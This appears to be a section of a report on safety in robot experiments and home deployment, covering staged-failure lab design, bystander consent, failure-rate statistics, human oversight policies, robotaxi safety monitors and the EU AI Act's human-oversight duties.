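| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings too far | It hits the participant | The participant sits behind a barrier, beyond the arm's full reach |
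| The robot drives to the wrong place | The participant comes within reach | Fixed stops on the floor keep the base in its area |
| The gripper opens early | A cup lands on someone or breaks | The robot handles only light plastic cups, over a padded tray |
| The participant reaches in to help | The arm traps a hand | Opening the gate in the barrier stops the arm |
| The stop button loses its connection | The arm keeps moving | Loss of the signal stops the arm |

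The staged failures have to be physically harmless. The robot drops a cup into the tray, puts it on the wrong shelf or stops short. It never fails by moving faster, pressing harder or approaching a person. The program that stages the failures has no access to the speed and force limits, so a mistake in the experiment can't disable them. The team rehearses the whole schedule eight times (320 attempts) with nobody inside the barrier.

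During an experiment, one person does nothing except watch the arm and hold the emergency stop. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) used this arrangement when professional dancers improvised in close contact with robot arms. Each of the two arms had its own stop operator, while other people ran the software, repositioned the robots and directed the dancers. Once, the wrong recorded movement played and the arm came surprisingly close to a table before an operator stopped it. In the street study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), the operator who drove the robot also worked its flag and peephole. Dividing an operator's attention like that would be a mistake with a heavy arm, as it was when Uber gave its safety drivers a second job.

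The stop operator in the kitchen tests the button before every session, hands over to someone else after half an hour, and never has to justify a stop. Participants may relax because an expert is watching, so the operator sits in the same place for everyone, and the researchers ask participants afterwards whether the operator's presence made a difference.

The team writes its stop rules before the first session. A session ends if the participant asks to stop or seems distressed, if the robot makes an unplanned movement, or if a sensor fails. The whole study pauses after any injury or any unplanned movement towards a person. It resumes only when the team has found the cause, repeated the rehearsals, and satisfied a reviewer from outside the project.

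Participants learn from the consent form that the robot will sometimes fail, that someone can stop it, that cameras are recording, and that they can leave with their full basic pay. The researchers withhold only the number and timing of the failures. *RFM-HRI* did not warn people that failures would occur, which makes the first failure more surprising. A general warning would do little harm to this kitchen study, because the warning is the same for both kitchens.

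Afterwards, the researchers explain which failures they staged, because participants might otherwise go home with a false idea of what such robots can do. Participants who object can then withdraw their data. If a hidden person had controlled the arm, the researchers would have to reveal that as well.

Incident reports cover anything unplanned, including near misses. Each report includes the video, the commands sent to the robot, the software version and the positions of everyone in the room. The team keeps staged failures in a separate log, because it could easily miss a real fault among them. Publishing the incidents would also help other groups. Liang and colleagues say that research groups repeat each other's mistakes because journals give them little reason to write about what went wrong.

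### People who never agreed to take part

Researchers cannot keep bystanders out of a plaza as they can out of a closed laboratory. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that an ethics board waived parts of the usual consent process for a study of rubbish-collecting robots in New York plazas. The board found that the risk was minimal, that the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. The researchers asked for consent afterwards from people who had interacted with the robots on camera, but not from those who only passed by. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) acknowledges that hiding the robots' operators could count as deception, and that this consent process may not suit other countries.

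Researchers can at least use signs to tell people that they are being recorded. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), researchers who filmed an airport's cleaning robots wore signs with a camera symbol and put a similar one on the robot.

People can consent to the use of a recording after an experiment, but this doesn't protect them from being hit by the robot during it. The robot therefore has to be safe for people who have never heard of the study, including anyone who can't read a sign about it.

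Much existing research regulation deals poorly with risks to bystanders, according to *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). SACHRP, a US government advisory committee, reached a similar view in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Federal rules require researchers to report unanticipated problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but contain few other provisions for people who aren't subjects.

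SACHRP recommends that ethics boards identify and reduce such risks when they are greater than those of daily life. It is most concerned about people who don't know they are exposed and cannot protect themselves. One of its examples is a trial of recycled water in people's homes, where residents have agreed to take part but their visitors have not. A toddler visiting a house with an experimental robot is in the same position as those visitors, and is less able than an adult to get out of the robot's way.

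### The rule of three

A robot that has never hurt anyone may simply not have had enough chances. Suppose it has completed n independent trials without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

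n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 1%. To support a claim of under 1 in 100,000, they need 300,000 such trials. The approximation is rougher for small samples. In *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station*, all nine participants followed the robot. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the share who would refuse at 33%, while the exact calculation gives 28%.

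Even if all 320 of the kitchen team's rehearsals are clean, the rate of dangerous movements could still be just under 1% per attempt. At that rate, the study's 1,600 attempts would include about 15 dangerous movements, so the participants need a barrier.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 470 trials to support the same claim. The team can't discard the failure and start counting again. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 separate attempts.

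In a supervised trial, the safety operator may stop the arm just before it hits something. Researchers should count this as a failure of the robot, even though the robot and operator together avoided a collision, unless they can show that the robot would have recovered on its own.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a robot does 30 jobs in each of 10 kitchens without a failure. If the main danger is a type of cupboard that its camera doesn't detect correctly, the robot has faced only 10 separate tests. The upper bound on the share of kitchens with such a cupboard is then 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give. Results from tidy kitchens also don't show how safe the robot is in cluttered ones.

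A software update can make a robot's old record irrelevant, because it may change how the robot moves in situations it used to handle well. If 100 homes each give a robot 50 jobs a day, they produce 150,000 jobs in a 30-day month. If the company releases a new version every month, a month without failures can support the claim that a version fails less than once in 50,000 jobs, but not less than once in 100,000. Combining months is justified only if the company can show that its updates didn't change the relevant behaviour.

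### Customers' homes as test sites

Only homes can supply so many jobs in realistic conditions. They also have owners who grow careless after six months without an incident, as well as pets and guests, all of which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But the safety operator is usually remote, and may be able to stop the arm if the connection holds but cannot free a trapped hand.

Customers face the risk, and they may think they have bought a finished product. If the company treats the work as product development rather than research, an ethics board may never review it. One adult's signature also isn't consent from the rest of the household. Companies should tell buyers plainly which abilities are still experimental, let them decline those abilities and still use the rest of the product, and give them a simple way to keep the robot off when visitors come.

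A cautious company would start in a mock home, then move to the homes of adult volunteers with a safety operator in the room. Once the robot works without an operator present, the company could limit it to low speeds and light, unbreakable objects. Each additional job would need its own safety record, since folding a thousand towels safely is no evidence that the robot can carry a kettle safely. For each update, the company could repeat a fixed set of laboratory tests and release the new version to a few homes first.

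The count also depends on what owners report. Someone who sweeps up a broken glass or pulls a child out of the robot's way may never tell the company. If owners report only one failure in five, 300,000 jobs without a report support a failure rate under 1 in 20,000, not 1 in 100,000. To claim a lower rate, the company has to check a sample of jobs itself, and it needs the household's permission to do that with cameras in a kitchen.

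## Close oversight compared with trust built on experience

A company that puts a robot into people's homes has to decide how much of its work someone should watch, and for how long. Under close oversight, a person approves or watches every action. Under learned reliance, users learn from experience where the robot fails and step in only there. Under stepwise permission, the robot may do only a short list of jobs alone, and the company or the owner adds a job once the robot has a good enough record at it.

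### The case for each policy

Close oversight makes most sense for a new robot, because nobody knows yet where it fails or which jobs are safe to leave to it. A person may also notice a danger that no designer thought of, and requiring approval lets them stop an action before it does harm. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved towards close oversight by putting a second person back in each test car. Some Californian legislators similarly wanted one remote worker for every three robotaxis.

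Researchers who study trust calibration tend to favour learned reliance. Beltrão and colleagues argue that people should keep updating their view of a system as they use it, and that designers should not aim only to raise trust. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, question the common assumption that assistive robots should be fully autonomous, because high autonomy can make people feel less in control of their surroundings. Learned reliance leaves users more of that control, because they decide job by job when the robot may act alone.

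Stepwise permission depends less on the owner's memory and attention. The record can come from thousands of homes, and the company can withdraw a permission after a bad failure. May Mobility's driverless cars already work partly this way, with a list of pre-approved behaviour.

A robot can be under more than one policy at a time. Jobs not yet on its permitted list still need close oversight, and an owner may also watch permitted jobs.

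### What watching is worth

Let f be the share of tasks at which the robot would fail, k the share of those failures that a watcher catches in time, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of watching one task. Watching pays when

c < f × k × L.

If each failure loses the owner 100 minutes and watching prevents 60% of failures, then watching a robot that fails at 10% of tasks saves an average of 6 minutes per task (0.10 × 0.60 × 100). If the robot fails at only 1% of tasks, watching saves an average of 36 seconds. Loading a dishwasher usually takes longer than that, so at that failure rate the owner does better not to watch.

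The formula leaves out the time lost when watchers interrupt a robot that would have succeeded. If they interrupt 5% of such attempts and waste 2 minutes each time, the value of watching falls by about another 6 seconds per task.

People also pay less attention as failures become rarer. The table shows what happens if the catch rate halves each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten. The halving is only an illustration, since attention probably falls at different speeds in different jobs.

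| Failure rate | Value of watching if the catch rate stays at 60% | Catch rate if it halves each time | Value of watching with the falling catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 36 seconds | 30% | 18 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3.6 seconds | 15% | 0.9 seconds |

An owner can get more from watching a robot by choosing which jobs to watch. Suppose a robot does 900 jobs in a tidy kitchen and fails once, then does 100 in a cluttered kitchen and fails 9 times. Watching takes 2 minutes per job and catches 60% of failures, and each failure caught saves 100 minutes. Watching all 1,000 jobs takes 2,000 minutes and saves 600. Watching only the jobs in the cluttered kitchen takes 200 minutes and saves 540. But the owner has to learn that clutter is the problem, either from experience or from the company's records.

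### Rare but severe failures

Suppose instead that the robot fails at one task in 10,000, but each failure injures someone and loses 100,000 minutes, about a year of full-time work. The average loss is 10 minutes per task, the same as for the robot that fails at 10% of tasks and loses 100 minutes each time. If the watcher still caught 60% of failures, watching would again prevent an average loss of 6 minutes per task.

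But hardly anyone could stay that alert for one failure in 10,000 tasks. If the catch rate halves again after the last row of the table, to 7.5%, watching prevents only 45 seconds of the average loss and leaves more than 9 minutes. A robot that saves its owner 5 minutes per task is then not worth using, whether or not anyone watches it.

The owner is unlikely to discover this from experience. At three tasks a day, there is about a 90% chance of nearly a year (1,000 tasks) without a failure. Kalluri credits Desai and colleagues with finding that operators match their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. But even if a robot failed 1% of the time, 82% of people would see no failure in their first 20 interactions.

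Stepwise permission works better, but only with a large shared record. A robot that saves 5 minutes per task and occasionally loses 100,000 minutes has to fail less than once in 20,000 tasks to be worth using. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60,000 tasks without a failure. That would take 55 years in one home or 20 days across 1,000 homes, provided the homes are similar and the software stays the same. It is usually easier to make the failure less severe, for example with a weaker arm, because that helps even when nobody is paying attention.

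### Approval or veto

Researchers have compared approval and veto directly, though mostly in simulated aviation. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested four levels of automated help for an operator managing four simulated drones, which had to destroy a set of targets in a limited time. At the highest level, the automation acted unless the operator objected. The mission plan changed often in some sessions and seldom in others.

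This veto arrangement performed best on several measures, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Performance was worst at the level just below it, where the software predicted busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators who saw these predictions tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once and became overwhelmed.

Most of the delay in the experiment occurred because operators lost track of what was happening. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, because someone has to follow events even when the vehicles need few commands.

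By contrast, Ruff and colleagues (2002) found in an experiment with simulated remotely operated vehicles that approval had clear advantages over both veto and manual control.

These results can both be right, because the better arrangement depends on how the harm from a delay compares with the harm from a failure. Suppose a busy supervisor would keep a robot waiting 2 minutes for approval, the robot fails at 1% of tasks, and an attentive supervisor would catch 60% of those failures. Letting the robot act unchecked under a veto then adds an average loss of 0.006 × L, where L is the loss from one failure, expressed as an equivalent number of minutes of delay. This exceeds the 2-minute wait only if L is more than about 333 minutes. The loss from a badly loaded dishwasher is much smaller than that, and the loss from a destroyed friendly target is far larger.

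Approval also protects people only if they understand what they are approving. In one experiment, 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while their automated flight systems proposed ways to follow instructions from air traffic control. Every descent included a conflict, such as an instruction with incompatible goals or a system that carried out an instruction wrongly. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the system go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the system did more than they expected.

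Supervisors with a veto must decide when to use it. Stepping in early may stop something that would have gone well, but waiting for proof of trouble may leave no time to fix it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, Dekker and Woods call this the dilemma of management by exception. A person watching a robot arm has the same dilemma, but has seconds to decide instead of minutes.

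### Robots with and without a supervisor

Adding a supervisor does not necessarily improve results, even before counting the supervisor's time. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, novices did not significantly improve on what the robot did alone.

Search robots in a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, give some evidence from real machines. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), one team's own account, reports that one person supervised four robots for 60 minutes and drove them by hand only for their four launches and five rescues. The team considered the rescues crucial to its result. But every run had a supervisor, so nobody can say how much worse the robots would have done alone. Between rescues, the supervisor also watched live video and checked the objects that the robots reported finding.

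There is less evidence on fixed and adaptive autonomy. Yuan and colleagues compared letting a robot arm decide when to ask with having a person watch and choose when to step in, but they did not test a robot whose permissions grew with its record.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to close oversight, learned reliance or stepwise permission with the same physical robot and followed them for months. Such a trial would be practical for common failures. Researchers would need about 4,700 tasks under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if failures got through in 1% of tasks under one policy and 0.5% under another. For rates of one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, they would need about 470,000 tasks under each, so an experiment is unlikely to settle which policy is best for the most dangerous failures.

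### Taking the monitor out of the car

Robotaxi companies make a large policy change when they remove the person who rides along to watch the car. Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles, or perhaps one crash every 200,000 miles counting unreported crashes.

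Nine crashes are too few for a precise rate, but even one crash per 120,000 miles, near the favourable end of the plausible range, would be worse than the human figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, because its reports include minor bumps that a human driver might never report. The comparison also can't show whether the monitors helped, because that depends on how many crashes they prevented.

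Suppose the monitors caught 60% of the crashes that would have happened. Without them, the cars would have crashed once every 22,000 miles, so the monitors prevented about one crash every 37,000 miles. At $30 an hour per monitor and an average speed of 15 mph, preventing a crash costs about $73,000. That is far too much to spend on avoiding a scraped bumper, but little to spend on preventing a death.

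Tesla began testing cars without human monitors inside in December 2025. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a video of an early ride in which another Tesla, which may have carried a monitor, followed the robotaxi. Few cars ran without monitors at first. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reports at most eight, of which only four still seemed to be in use in March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August.

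In July, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the earlier rate, one would expect about seven crashes over that distance. If "notable" covered every kind of crash in the earlier count, this record would be strong evidence of improvement, because the chance of having no crashes at the earlier rate is only about one in a thousand.

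But Tesla did not define "notable." If it covers only crashes that injure someone, and one of the nine earlier crashes would have qualified, an unimproved fleet would have had a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without such a crash. Even if "notable" covers every crash, the rule of three supports only a rate below one crash per 127,000 miles.

Later evidence is less favourable. Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a critic's analysis of federal data from November, finds that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles driven. Removing the monitors may not have caused the rise, because Tesla had also expanded to other cities. Having both a monitor and a remote operator did not guarantee safety either. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which a remote operator was driving while a monitor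 sat behind the wheel.

A company could learn more by running the same software on the same streets with monitors in a randomly chosen half of its cars. It would also need to publish how often the monitors stepped in and what a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise.

### Reassurance and false confidence

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know that a person takes part in its decisions, but that people often perform poorly as overseers. The claim about trust concerns AI decisions in general, so it doesn't establish that robotaxi passengers feel safer with a monitor aboard. Even if they do, a survey of their comfort can't measure how many crashes the monitor prevents.

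A company's wording can add to the problem. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a person as "in", "on" or next to the loop reveals little about who controls what. Human oversight might mean a person who can stop a robot within a second or one who reads a report the next morning. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

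Suppose a robot fails at 10% of its tasks and a remote supervisor catches 60% of the failures, so 4% of tasks still go wrong. An owner who believes the supervisor catches 90% expects only 1% to go wrong. If the robot is worth using only when fewer than 3% of tasks go wrong, the owner will use it when they shouldn't. This can happen even if the owner knows how often the robot fails, because they overtrust the supervisor.

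Overseers can also accept a machine's output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians may still have made fewer errors overall with the AI, but their review was clearly not an independent check.

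These objections apply to untested claims that oversight works. A company can test its oversight by staging harmless faults and counting how many its supervisors catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, the catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than assuming they catch everything. The staged faults have to be about as rare as real ones, because supervisors who expect a test every few minutes will watch more closely than usual.

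### When a good record does not carry over

Experience can mislead people too. In one of Kalluri's simulations, teams with an unreliable robot reached the highest trust of any scenario (73.2) but succeeded at only 33.4% of their tasks. The scenario with the highest productivity had the lowest trust (38.2). The simulations involved no real people, so these results mainly show that trust can diverge from performance under the rules Kalluri chose. They are still a reason not to assume that more time with a robot always makes trust more accurate.

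Stepwise permission avoids relying on one person's impressions, but someone has to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a record. If the categories are too broad, successes at easy jobs hide failures at hard ones. A company could even get permission by filling the record with easy jobs, much as Chen and colleagues' robot gained trust by starting with plastic bottles.

Building a track record takes a long time when tasks are divided into narrow categories. A robot that saves 5 minutes with each success and loses 100 with each failure has to succeed more than about 95% of the time to save time overall. Showing that it does takes roughly 60 tasks in a row without a failure. Ten kinds of object in five kinds of room make 50 combinations, which would require about 3,000 tasks, or nearly three years' work at three tasks a day. A company can use records from other homes, but it has to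 assume that one family's cluttered kitchen is much like another's.

Supervisors also need a rule for when to withdraw permissions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models this choice for AI agents that write software. In its main example, an agent looks for a file in the wrong place, even though its earlier search had found the right one, and later wrongly reports that a setup step is missing. The supervisor can let the agent continue, check its work more closely or take over, and must also decide when to give control back.

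How closely to watch a robot after a failure depends on whether that failure makes another more likely. If the robot fails at 1% of tasks purely by chance, breaking a glass doesn't change that rate, and watching the next task is still worth 36 seconds if doing so catches 60% of failures. If the glass broke because a finger joint is loose, the failure rate may now be 10%, and watching is worth 6 minutes per task until somebody repairs the joint. The owner usually can't tell whether chance or a fault was the cause, so it makes sense to watch more closely after a failure and less closely after a run of successes, even though this sometimes wastes time on a robot that has no fault.

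### The EU's duty of human oversight

European law leaves room for any of the three policies. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises this as requiring that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

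The law does not require a person to approve every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer under Article 14 stands outside the normal chain of decisions but can step in. A person who approves every action without understanding it might therefore satisfy the law less well than one who watches only the risky jobs and knows when to stop them. The paper also points out that it is hard to say how effective oversight must be, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

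The European Union postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. These dates do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already on the market when its date arrives is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly.

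Most robots in this report count as machinery, so the duty will apply to them through the Machinery Regulation instead, also by 2 August 2028. The requirements to be carried over include Article 14 but not Article 26, according to the wording in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot that a trained person could stop in time, but the amendment itself does not require the business using the robot to provide that person.
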